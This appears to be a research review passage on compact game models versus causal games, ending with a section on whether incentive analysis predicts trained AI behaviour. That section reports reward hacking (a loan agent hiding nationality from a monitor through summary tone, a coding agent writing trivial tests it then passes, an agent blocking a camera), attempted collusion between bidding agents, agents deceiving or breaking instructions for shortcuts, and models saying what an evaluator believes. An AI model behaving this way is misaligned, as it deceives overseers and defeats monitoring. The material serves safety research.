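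## What payoff-based models can say about interventions

Graphical games and action-graph games contain no causal arrows, but an analyst can still use them to predict the effects of many interventions by changing the game and solving it again. If a regulator bans 40 of the 100 platforms from posting polarising content, the analyst deletes that action for those 40. Each of the other 60 still gains 0.06 clicks by polarising, so all 60 do it, and every platform's expected clicks fall from 18 to 12 + 0.06 × 60 = 15.6. For a tax of 0.1 clicks on polarising posts, the analyst subtracts 0.1 from the payoffs for that action. No platform then polarises, as with the earlier cost of the same size. If the other players don't know about a change, the analyst keeps their old policies and only recalculates the payoffs.

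A serious reply to the case for causal games is that an analyst who only needs to solve a changed game may as well use whichever form can handle the most players.

### Votes in the Senate

Two computer scientists have applied this approach to real networks, under the name "causal strategic inference". Irfan and Ortiz (2013), in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*, use a kind of graphical game in which each player i chooses xᵢ = 1 (yes) or xᵢ = −1 (no) and gets the payoff

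xᵢ × (Σ wⱼᵢ xⱼ − bᵢ).

The sum runs over the other players, wⱼᵢ is the influence of player j on player i, and bᵢ is player i's threshold. A player should therefore vote yes if the weighted sum of the others' votes is above the threshold, and no if it is below. Influence can be negative, as it might be between senators from opposing parties.

Irfan and Ortiz fitted such games to voting records. Their game for the US Senate of 2007–2009 has 100 players and 762 non-zero influences, so specifying it takes only 862 numbers. They found all 310,608 of its pure-strategy equilibria in about seven hours on a desktop computer.

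They then looked for small groups of senators whose votes would determine everyone else's. Their method fixes a group's votes and keeps only the equilibria that contain them. A group can count as "most influential" if only the desired equilibrium remains, with smaller groups preferred. Fixing six senators' votes at yes was enough to leave a unanimous yes as the only equilibrium. They also found four Republicans whose no votes would rule out every equilibrium with the 60 yes votes needed to end a filibuster.

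But this method filters outcomes as an observation would, and it can mistake a follower for a leader. Suppose Ann copies Bea's vote, while Bea and Cal copy each other and ignore Ann. The game has two equilibria in which no one randomizes. All three vote yes in the first and no in the second. Ann votes yes only in the first, so Ann by herself counts as a most influential group for a unanimous yes. Yet if someone forced Ann to vote yes, Bea and Cal could still vote no.

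Irfan and Ortiz's *Causal Strategic Inference in a Game-Theoretic Model of Multiplayer Networked Microfinance Markets* (2018) distinguishes two ways to fix a player's action. The first, used in the Senate study, leaves the game unchanged and keeps only the equilibria in which the player takes that action. The second changes the player's payoffs so that the action is always best. This corresponds to an intervention, and it can give an answer when filtering leaves no equilibria. In the earlier commitment example, the leader never plays Bottom in equilibrium, so filtering for Bottom leaves nothing. If the leader's payoffs are changed to make Bottom always best, the follower plays Right, as it should.

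Every equilibrium that passes the filter is also an equilibrium when the votes are forced, but forcing votes can create new equilibria. The result about the four Republicans therefore applies only when they would choose to vote no, given how everyone else votes. If a party leader compelled them to vote no, an outcome with 60 yes votes might become stable.

It is also doubtful that the influences are causal. *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (2012), which fits the same kind of game to Senate votes, notes that voting records are observational and evaluates the games by how well they predict votes. In a similar game that Irfan and Ortiz fitted to the Supreme Court, the strongest positive influence runs from Justice Scalia to Justice Thomas. A shared legal philosophy could produce that result even if neither justice influenced the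 other.

### Lenders and villages

The same researchers' work on small loans to poor households comes closer to genuine intervention. In *Causal Strategic Inference in Networked Microfinance Economies* (2014), Irfan and Ortiz model a market in which each lender has a fixed sum to lend and sets its interest rate so that borrowers take all of it. Each village borrows as much as it can repay, only from lenders with a branch there, and somewhat prefers to spread its loans across lenders. Irfan and Ortiz prove that an equilibrium always exists.

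They fitted the model to one snapshot of the market in Bolivia, with eight lenders and ten regions, and one in Bangladesh, with seven lenders or groups of lenders and 464 areas. They then changed the market, kept the fitted parameters and solved the model again. The model made three main predictions:

- Giving a small Bolivian lender as much money to lend as the market leader would lower interest rates at the other lenders too.
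- Closing Bangladesh's government-owned lenders would raise every other lender's rate by about half a percentage point.
- If one Bolivian lender opened branches in every region, all lenders' rates would rise, because more villages would compete for the same amount of money.

The third prediction illustrates what solving the whole game can add, since one might expect more branches to increase competition and lower rates.

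However, these predictions depend heavily on how the model represents the market. In the 2018 paper, Irfan and Ortiz also fitted two simpler models to the Bangladeshi data. When they removed the government-owned lenders, one model predicted no change in the remaining lenders' rates, and the other predicted rises of 7.6 to 9.2 percentage points. They could not tell from the snapshot alone which prediction was right. They had to assume how villages earn money, how they choose loans, and which of these facts stay the same when a lender closes. Those are causal assumptions, although the model expresses them as formulas instead of arrows.

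Little evidence supports the main model. The model put one large lender's equilibrium rate at about 12%, below the observed 15%, and that lender cut its rate to 12.5% in late 2005. Irfan and Ortiz also note that the highest equilibrium rate in the model, 13.4975%, is consistent with a later official cap of about 13.5%. Neither comparison tests a predicted effect of an intervention. In the model, a cap at 13.5% would change nothing, because no lender charges more than that at equilibrium.

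### Which questions have answers

The next table sorts questions by whether we can answer them using a basic graphical game or action-graph game. The examples use the platforms and their shared user.

| Question | Answerable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if a platform must post neutral content? | Yes | The action is already in the game, so the analyst deletes the alternative and solves again. |
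| What happens if polarising posts incur a tax? | Yes | The tax changes the payoffs for one action by a known amount. |
| What happens if a platform closes? | Yes, with new payoffs | The existing payoffs cover each thing the platform might post but may not cover its absence. |
| What happens if a regulator keeps the user moderate? | No | The game omits the user's opinion, and the same payoffs fit models in which it does and doesn't affect clicks. |
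| Does a platform gain clicks by changing the user's opinion? | No | Each payoff combines all the routes from posts to clicks. |
| What would a platform post if it could first see the user's opinion? | No | Everyone moves at once, and the payoffs are averages over the opinions the platform would see. |
| This user became extreme after two platforms polarised. Would one have been enough? | No | Average payoffs do not record what happened to this user. |

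When a graphical game or action-graph game can't answer a question about an intervention, an analyst can build a new game with new payoffs that can. But to calculate those payoffs, the analyst must already know how posts, opinions and clicks affect one another. A causal game records that knowledge, so the analyst can reuse it for the next question.

Even a plain causal game cannot answer the last question. In the two-platform example, the user becomes extreme with probability 0.8 if both platforms polarise and 0.5 if one does. If each user has a fixed level of resistance, and becomes extreme when enough platforms polarise to overcome it, then one platform would have been enough for a user who became extreme under both with probability 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. If the outcome with one platform would instead have been an independent random draw, the probability is 50%. Choosing between these answers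 requires a structural causal game.

### Chance events as extra players

If a payoff-based model of a simultaneous game includes the user as another player, whose "action" is to become extreme or stay moderate, the user's opinion will be statistically independent of the posts in a Nash equilibrium. This is because players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently, so Bhat and Leyton-Brown calculate the probability of a combination of actions by multiplying the players' separate probabilities.

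In model A with two platforms, a platform gets 10 clicks from a moderate user and 20 from an extreme one. Both platforms polarise, and the user is extreme 80% of the time, so each platform expects 18 clicks. If the user is instead modelled as a third player who becomes extreme with probability 0.8 whatever the platforms post, each platform still expects 18 clicks. But a platform that switches to neutral posts now also expects 18, when the true figure is 15, so the platforms no longer have a reason to polarise.

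Giving the user preferences doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the user likes to be extreme when the posts are polarising. The user's action may then match the posts in equilibrium, but a platform considering different posts still assumes that the user's action would stay the same. Correlated equilibrium, a broader concept that lets players' actions depend on shared signals, makes the same assumption.

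A cleverer version does work. The extra player chooses how the user would respond, before anyone knows what the platforms post. With two platforms, four types of user are enough:

- 20% become extreme whatever the platforms post;
- 30% become extreme if at least one platform polarises;
- 30% become extreme only if both do;
- 20% never become extreme.

These types are independent of the posts, as the game requires, and they give the right payoffs for every combination of posts. An analyst can even represent the regulator's intervention by making every user the type who never becomes extreme. In model A, each platform then gets 10 clicks.

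The extra player serves the same purpose as Heckerman and Shachter's mapping variables and has the same drawbacks. The number of types can become very large, and the modeller usually can't learn from experiments on users how common each type is. The modeller also has to set the probabilities of the types by hand, because a player with no preferences could choose any of them in equilibrium. Adding a player therefore works reasonably well for chance events that nobody in the game influences, such as the weather, but poorly for events that the players cause.

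### Action-graph games with time and chance

Jiang and colleagues designed temporal action-graph games, the form they used for the tollbooth, to combine counts with chance and observation. The game runs through a series of time steps. In each step:

1. The agents due to move observe some of the earlier decisions, counts and chance variables.
2. They all move at once, and the game updates the number of times that agents have chosen each action.
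3. Chance variables take their values, with probabilities that can depend on the counts and on other chance variables.
4. Agents receive payoffs for the actions they chose, which can depend on both counts and chance variables.

This form can store the example of 100 platforms in 105 numbers, compared with 10,401 for the causal game with running totals. The user's opinion is a chance variable that depends on the number of platforms that polarise, so its table has 101 rows. The payoff for each of the two actions depends only on the opinion, so each action needs two numbers. Unlike a basic action-graph game, this form also distinguishes model A from model B, because in model B the payoffs would depend on the number of platforms that polarise and not on the opinion.

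Once the agents in a temporal action-graph game choose their policies, the game becomes a Bayesian network over decisions, counts, chance variables and payoffs. Jiang and colleagues also show how to translate any such game into a MAID, and prove that any MAID can be represented as a temporal action-graph game of the same order of size. The arrows from decisions to counts are clearly causal, but those between chance variables need not be. A chance variable can't take its value before its parents do, but an arrow between two variables in the same time step can point either way. For example, a modeller could draw opinion → session length when the true causal direction is the reverse, and make the same mistake about incentives as with an ordinary MAID.

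The paper uses "causal independence" to mean only that several causes contribute separately to one effect, as individual choices do to a count. Hammond and colleagues group temporal action-graph games with other descendants of MAIDs, and say that none of them "incorporate rigorous causal reasoning".

A modeller could fix this by requiring the Bayesian network to be causal whatever policies the agents choose, which is the requirement that defines causal games. But it can be unclear what intervening on a count means. At the tollbooth, a faulty sign might tell drivers that a lane contains two cars when it contains five. The modeller has to represent the sign as a separate variable, because setting the count itself to two would also make the lane less crowded.

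The paper proves results about size and payoff calculation, not incentives. But if the arrows are causal, an analyst can apply the existing incentive tests to the MAID obtained by translation. The MAID's tables may be enormous, but the tests depend only on its arrows. So when each agent decides once and the other agents' policies are held fixed, any incentive the tests rule out is absent from the original game.

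The tests would no longer be complete, though. Their completeness proofs depend on being free to choose any tables, while in a temporal action-graph game the tables for count variables must give the actual counts. Suppose five cars have each joined one of two lanes, and the next driver can see how many are in the first lane. The graph test indicates that seeing the number in the second lane could also be valuable, but it would add nothing because the driver can subtract the first number from five.

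### Tables stored as trees

Storing a causal game's tables as trees can also save space when a variable matters only if an agent takes a particular action. Suppose an agent sends a message over one of 20 channels, each busy or free, and only the chosen channel affects its payoff. A plain table has a row for every combination of the agent's choice and the 20 channels' states, or 20 × 2²⁰ ≈ 21 million rows. A tree branches first on the agent's choice and then on the state of that channel, so it has only 40 leaves.

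A tree doesn't save space here, because the probability that the user becomes extreme depends on how many of the 100 platforms polarise. A tree that checks the platforms one by one has to check all of them on every branch, so it has 2¹⁰⁰ end points, as many as the plain table has rows. To shrink it, the modeller would have to merge branches with the same count so far, which means using the running totals again.

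A tree also contains information about incentives that the graph leaves out. Suppose polarising posts make a user extreme and get a recommender 15 clicks whatever the user's opinion. Neutral posts leave the user moderate, and get 12 clicks from a moderate user and 8 from an extreme one. The recommender chooses polarising posts. It would get 15 clicks even if the user had stayed moderate, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. The graph test flags one anyway, because there is a path from posts through opinion to clicks. The payoffs in the tree show that opinion doesn't affect clicks when the posts are polarising.

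Even a better test based on trees couldn't simply ignore this path. It could conclude only that the incentive is absent if polarising is the recommender's only optimal action. In that case, the posts change the user's opinion, but their clicks don't depend on it. Clicks on neutral posts do depend on the user's opinion, though neutral posts don't change it. The incentive can therefore appear when the numbers change and the tree stays the same. Suppose neutral posts got 16 clicks from a moderate user instead of 12. The recommender would then post neutral content. If the user's opinion responded as though the posts were polarising, the recommender's clicks would fall from 16 to 8, so it would have the incentive.

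### Models that fit together

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, from May 2026, tries to make causal models easier to build and solve by joining smaller ones. Its models can contain input variables without probabilities. The modeller joins two models by using variables from the first as inputs to the second, and these shared variables form a "bridge".

For example, a consumer decides how much to spend this year and how much next year, and savings are the bridge between the two decisions. The analyst finds the best policy for next year at each level of savings, then uses the results to choose this year's policy. This works if the second part's decisions and observations d-separate the bridge from the second part's utilities. The paper proves that, under this condition, no decision in the second part strategically relies on one in the first.

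A brute-force search has to check every pair of policies. If there are |π₁| policies for the first part, |π₂| for the second and |Y| possible values of the bridge, composition reduces the number of checks from

|π₁| × |π₂| to |π₂| × |Y| + |π₁|.

With 1,000 policies for each part and ten levels of savings, this reduces the number of checks from 1,000,000 to 11,000. The reduction is smaller when the bridge has more possible values. In one of the paper's examples, people who spend more this year get used to it and enjoy next year's spending less, so the bridge must include past spending as well as savings. With ten levels of each, the number of checks rises to 101,000. Composition no longer reduces the number of checks once the bridge has as many values as the first part has policies.

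The published version covers only a single agent and leaves games to future work. Extending it is difficult because a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, as in the adviser example, whereas a single agent's best achievable payoff in the second part is one number for each value of the bridge. The agents in the first part would have to know which equilibrium to expect. Composition also does not shrink a table with 100 parents, so it would have to be combined with counts to represent a crowd.

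### What a combined formalism would have to prove

Temporal action-graph games already come close to combining compactness with support for causal analysis, since one small model can represent many agents and the variables they influence. However, they lack a causal definition and theorems about it.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* proves that four primitive operations can produce any intervention on a causal game. The first theorem needed is a version of this result for compact models, which would also have to show which interventions keep the model small. Forcing one platform to post neutral content keeps it small, because the modeller only has to restrict that platform's actions. If a new law made the user see a different selection of platforms depending on exactly which ones polarise, a count of polarising platforms would no longer be enough, and the model could grow exponentially.

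A second theorem would have to give incentive tests that are complete for models with real counts and tree-shaped tables. These tests should account for the fact that the driver at the tollbooth can work out the second lane from the first. They should also run in time that depends on the size of the compact model, without first expanding it into one variable for each agent and each running total.

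Even if both theorems hold when the other agents' policies are fixed, they might not solve the multi-agent problem. To predict incentives when agents adapt, the formalism would also need a definition that handles multiple equilibria and a method for checking it without listing them all. Compact storage alone won't provide such a method, since even detecting a second equilibrium is NP-hard in graphical games.

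## Whether the predictions hold for trained AI systems

The incentive theorems assume an agent with an optimal policy. Training may instead produce a policy that is far from optimal, or one that is optimal for something other than the intended reward. A designer can therefore diagram a situation correctly and still mispredict how the trained system will behave in it. Only a few experiments provide evidence about this, and the most informative ones involve a single agent.

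### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal influence diagram to explain a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. A hack is multi-step if it requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, a coding agent might write easy tests and then pass them with bad code.

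Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for its immediate reward and for all the expected reward that follows. An early action can therefore earn credit by setting up a later hack. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that credit. In state s, it trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look good to the overseer in advance. The overseer may be a person, a written rule or another model. It must not base its approval on how the action actually turned out.

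In the diagram for ordinary training, each action leads to a state, each state leads to the next, and every state produces a reward that counts as utility. MONA's diagram has the same chain of states, but only the current step's immediate reward and approval count as utility for the current action. The theorem follows from the path test for instrumental control incentives. An ordinary agent has such an incentive on the states and rewards of the current step and all later steps, while a MONA agent has one only on the current step's state, immediate reward and approval.

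The theorem shows only which incentives each graph admits. One incentive remains under MONA, since the agent can still gain by making a human rater wrongly believe that an action will turn out well.

### Loans, tests and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the loan task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor, which is another copy of the model, deducts reward if the summary mentions or hints at nationality. In the artificial data, the correct decision matches the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. Correct decisions earn 1 and wrong ones −1. An agent that ignores nationality can average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that conveys nationality in the summary without the monitor detecting it can average 1.

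In ordinary training, the summary's reward also depends on the decision, so a coded summary can receive 0.6 more reward than a neutral one. Under MONA, the summary's reward depends only on the monitor's verdict, which is the same for both summaries if the monitor doesn't detect the code.

In five runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored above 0.4 and the MONA agents scored about 0.4. The monitor penalised almost nothing in either case. English nationality counted as grounds for rejection in the data, and the ordinary agents had learned to describe the same finances in gloomier terms when the applicant was English. To check that nationality was causing the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. This sharply lowered the scores of the ordinary agents but not the MONA agents.

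In the coding task, a model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to solve it. It earns a reward if the tests are valid and correct, and more if its code passes them. When asked to sort a list after about 500 training steps, an agent trained in the ordinary way wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Over ten runs, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse results on separate, high-quality tests. The setting was somewhat contrived, because the prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance.

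The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with a box, push both boxes in and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original experiment's released data, along with the best result from new, much shorter runs in which the overseer was a learned model.

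| Training | Approximate steps | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA, learned approval | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

### Testing the diagram or the method

These comparisons test the training method more than the diagram. Even without a diagram, one could predict that an algorithm that gives summaries no credit for later decisions will not teach an agent to prepare those decisions. The diagram adds the more exact condition that no path may run from an action through its later consequences to anything that counts as its reward.

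An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues tests that condition directly. It kept the one-step training in the loan task but changed the approval. A frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. This restores the path from the summary through the decision to the agent's utility, so the graph again admits an incentive to influence the decision. The hacking returned, with the agent using the tone of its summaries to sway the frozen model, so even short-sighted agents can be unsafe.

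Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether MONA agents avoid hacks only because they never find them. They started a Camera Dropbox agent with a policy that always hacked. Under MONA, it unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

Training does not always produce the behaviour that an agent's incentives predict. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the agent earned more by mentioning nationality. An optimal agent would have mentioned it openly. The ordinary agent still signalled nationality through the tone of its summaries, probably because the model already tended to avoid mentioning it before training and so rarely tried doing so.

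The only test with more than one agent was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was willing to pay more than the other in exactly half of them. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to produce collusion, with the bidder who had the higher limit winning each auction for almost nothing. The agents did try to collude. In one scheme, an agent opened at 0.0001 to signal a high limit and at 0.01 to signal a low one. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the learning set-up. The result doesn't refute the theorem, because a graph that admits an incentive doesn't guarantee that training will find a way to exploit it. So far, though, the experiments support the diagram's predictions only for a single agent.

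The graph test also can't predict how much hacking will occur. Training can credit an action with the rewards of the next few steps, a compromise between MONA and ordinary training. In Camera Dropbox, hacking became more common as this horizon grew. When blocking the camera took three boxes instead of one, longer horizons remained safe. The graph test can't determine the longest safe horizon, because that depends on how many steps the easiest hack takes.

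### What MONA costs

MONA agents earn less measured reward almost by definition. That was a benefit in the loan and coding tasks, where the reward they missed came from cheating, but it would be a loss in other tasks. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move would not have approved it, so MONA would probably not have taught it.

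The size of the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the overseer's approval equals the value an optimal policy would go on to achieve. If approval instead reflects the value an expert would go on to achieve, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

Real overseers will be less exact, and Heath's runs suggest that this could matter a lot. The best learned overseer allowed no hacking, but the agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Most configurations had only one run, and the runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, so longer training might restore the agent's competence or bring the hacking back.

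Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. They do not recommend it for current systems, whose hacks people can mostly detect and correct.

### Steering a team through one agent

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a MAID a larger role. It examines whether designers can guide a whole team by guiding only one member. The agents share a reward for a task with several equally good equilibria, and the designers prefer an equilibrium with some additional property. They reward one agent for that property and give it an extra neural network, called a pre-policy. This network reads the agent's observations and a guidance signal, and passes its output to the part of the agent that estimates how good each action is. Because the other agents learn at the same time and can adapt, this is a pre-policy intervention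 in the sense used for causal games.

The experiments used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, and a navigation game with simultaneous moves. In the main Hanabi experiment, the desired property was a human convention called "5 Save". Each method had five runs with different random seeds.

| Compared with | Performance on the shared task | Additional property |
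|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Independent learners improved to about the level of centrally trained teams | Achieved only with guidance |
| The extra reward without the pre-policy | Better with the pre-policy | Achieved by both |
| Pre-policies for every agent | About the same | Better with one targeted agent |
| Two existing methods that guide the whole team towards the task alone | Better with one targeted agent | Not a goal of those methods |

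The paper uses the diagram to predict which learning methods will work. Without guidance, each agent's best decision rule depends on the others', so the relevance graph has a cycle and agents that learn separately keep disrupting one another's progress. The diagram for the targeted intervention has no such cycle, and separate learners did better with the intervention, as predicted.

That is encouraging, but the prediction seems to rest on a simplification. Adding a parent to one decision does not break a cycle if every agent's payoff still depends on the others' actions. The agents in these experiments share the task reward, so their decisions should still rely on one another by Koller and Milch's test. The graphs also don't explain why guiding every agent worked less well, since the paper's diagram for that case has no cycle either. The paper attributes the difference to the difficulty of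 learning compatible goals for many agents at once.

The paper also treats high compliance with "5 Save" as strong evidence that the team reached the preferred equilibrium. Compliance shows that the agents follow the convention, but one of them might still do better by changing its policy. The results support the training method more strongly than the analysis behind it. The method also requires designers to know the structure of the diagram in advance.

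### Systems that learn a different goal

The most serious objection to incentive analysis is that a trained system may not pursue the utility in the diagram. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a version of this. Suppose two utilities make the same policies optimal throughout training but very different policies optimal elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish among agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong utility in new situations.

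The paper's example is a system trained on an engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of whether the code is correct. The two differ only when the code contains bugs that the engineer would miss.

The main theorem applies this to training an AI system to report honestly what it believes about facts its developers cannot observe. It assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, that each question is only about a variable's value, and that the system is not mistaken about what it observes. It also assumes that the evaluator makes no errors in training but would make some elsewhere. Under these conditions, no training strategy that depends only on behaviour guarantees an honest agent, because it may instead produce one that says what the evaluator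 would believe. Honest agents remain possible, and the theorem does not cover training that uses evidence from inside the network.

Defenders of incentive analysis can reply that it still describes what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues make this argument about MONA, which they say "just removes the incentive from RL" to hack and cannot stop a model from hacking for other reasons. An analyst can also redraw the diagram with each goal the system might have learned, although this helps only with goals that somebody has thought of. For example, if the code checker's goal is the engineer's approval and its answers can influence what the engineer believes, the new diagram admits an incentive to mislead the engineer.

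*Instrumental Choices* (2026) gave language-model agents realistic tasks in which breaking an instruction offered a useful shortcut. The agents rarely took the shortcut, but they took it more often when it became more useful or necessary. This change had a larger effect than raising the stakes or telling the agent that its existence was threatened, which is what one would expect if incentives were part of the cause.

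*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in the base version of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, internal activity strongly reflected which action had the higher payoff, but the model's choices reflected it only weakly. When the experimenters shifted that activity in the direction associated with the incentive, the model's preference moved towards the better action in all nine games where one action was better whatever the opponent did, though the effects were weak overall. A diagram with the correct payoffs would have predicted this model's choices poorly, even though its internal activity contained the relevant information.

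### Where an agent ends and who shapes its goals

Analysts can also disagree about what counts as the agent, as the Q-learning example showed. MONA's theorem offers a partial answer by treating each action as a separate decision with its own utility, even though one network both writes the loan summary and makes the loan decision. An analyst who modelled that network as a single agent maximising its total reward would have predicted hacking under MONA, but none appeared. During training, the modeller can therefore draw the agent's boundary in a principled way, by matching each decision with the rewards that train it, but no such rule exists for a finished system that no longer receives rewards.

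Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a broader criticism, mainly of a measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. The measure counts a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it optimises that goal. For example, a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in one maze may fit all three. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure describes how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

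They also argue that single-agent diagrams mishandle agents that influence one another. In their example, two mice looking for the same cheese move at the same time, and each observes the other's move. The resulting graph has a cycle, so the usual formula for probabilities no longer applies. They accept that MAIDs can represent such situations, but object that the work of solving a MAID grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and that solving one requires strong assumptions about what the agents know.

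Part of this objection is wrong. If the mice move simultaneously, neither can base its move on the other's, so the MAID has no cycle. The relevance graph may have a cycle, but that only means an analyst has to solve the two decisions together. The single-agent incentive tests also don't require an equilibrium when the other agents' policies are fixed. The objection is stronger when the other agents adapt, but the incentive theory for that case is incomplete anyway.

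This objection is strongest when agents change one another's goals. Suppose a user is deciding whether to join a video platform that will change the user's tastes. Joining is worth 2 by the user's present tastes and 8 by the new ones, while staying away is worth 5 by both. A modeller can draw tastes as a variable that the platform influences and that affects the user's utility, but must still decide whether the user chooses by present or future tastes. Joining is optimal only if the user chooses by future tastes. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) can represent either assumption but gives no reason to prefer one.

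Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would settle what its goals are. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given a network's weights could identify the task no better than chance. They concede that this result may be due to the classifier. The experiment also provides little evidence about internal activity, which carried information about incentives in Qwen2.5.

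They propose putting agents in realistic simulations and observing how goal-directed behaviour develops. This would catch effects that nobody had drawn in a diagram. But finding out why the agents behave as they do would still require intervening on particular variables, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality.

### Groups of language models

Experiments suggest that incentives also affect how groups of language models behave. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tested six families of models in twelve experiments that added institutions such as wages, oversight and elections one at a time. Most models, including ones that had been reliably honest, started making deals when they received a salary or deceiving others when they were anonymous. Causal games are well suited to analysing results like these because each institution changes what some agent observes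 or earns.

So far, researchers have mostly used the diagrams alongside such experiments rather than to test predictions. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which language models play the hidden-role game Among Us, cites causal-game accounts of deception as background. *TodyComm* (2026) trains a team of language models to decide who should communicate with whom, and an appendix restates the method as a MAID. Each pattern of communication gives a different MAID, so an analyst could work out which decisions rely on which others under each pattern. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) uses a causal influence diagram to change a single agent's behaviour rather than to predict it. The agent draws a diagram of its own task, consults it before acting and revises it afterwards.

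*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studies language models that share network capacity or compete as firms choosing how much to produce. In the production game, each firm's profit depends on the other firms only through their total output, a structure that action-graph games represent compactly. According to the paper, the results depend on the prompts and models used.

Searches up to December 2026 found no study that modelled the same group of language-model agents both as a causal game and as a graphical or action-graph game. Software is one obstacle. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library that finds Nash equilibria in multi-agent causal diagrams, but its tests for the four incentives covered only diagrams with a single decision.

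A small comparison would still be feasible, with language models running the two platforms from the earlier example. Some groups would play in model A and others in model B, and the experimenter would then announce that the user will stay moderate. The causal game predicts that only the groups in model A, where clicks depend on the user's opinion, will lose their incentive to polarise after the announcement. Repeating the experiment with 100 platforms would show whether language models respond to a gain of only 0.06 clicks, as the equilibrium of the action-graph game assumes.
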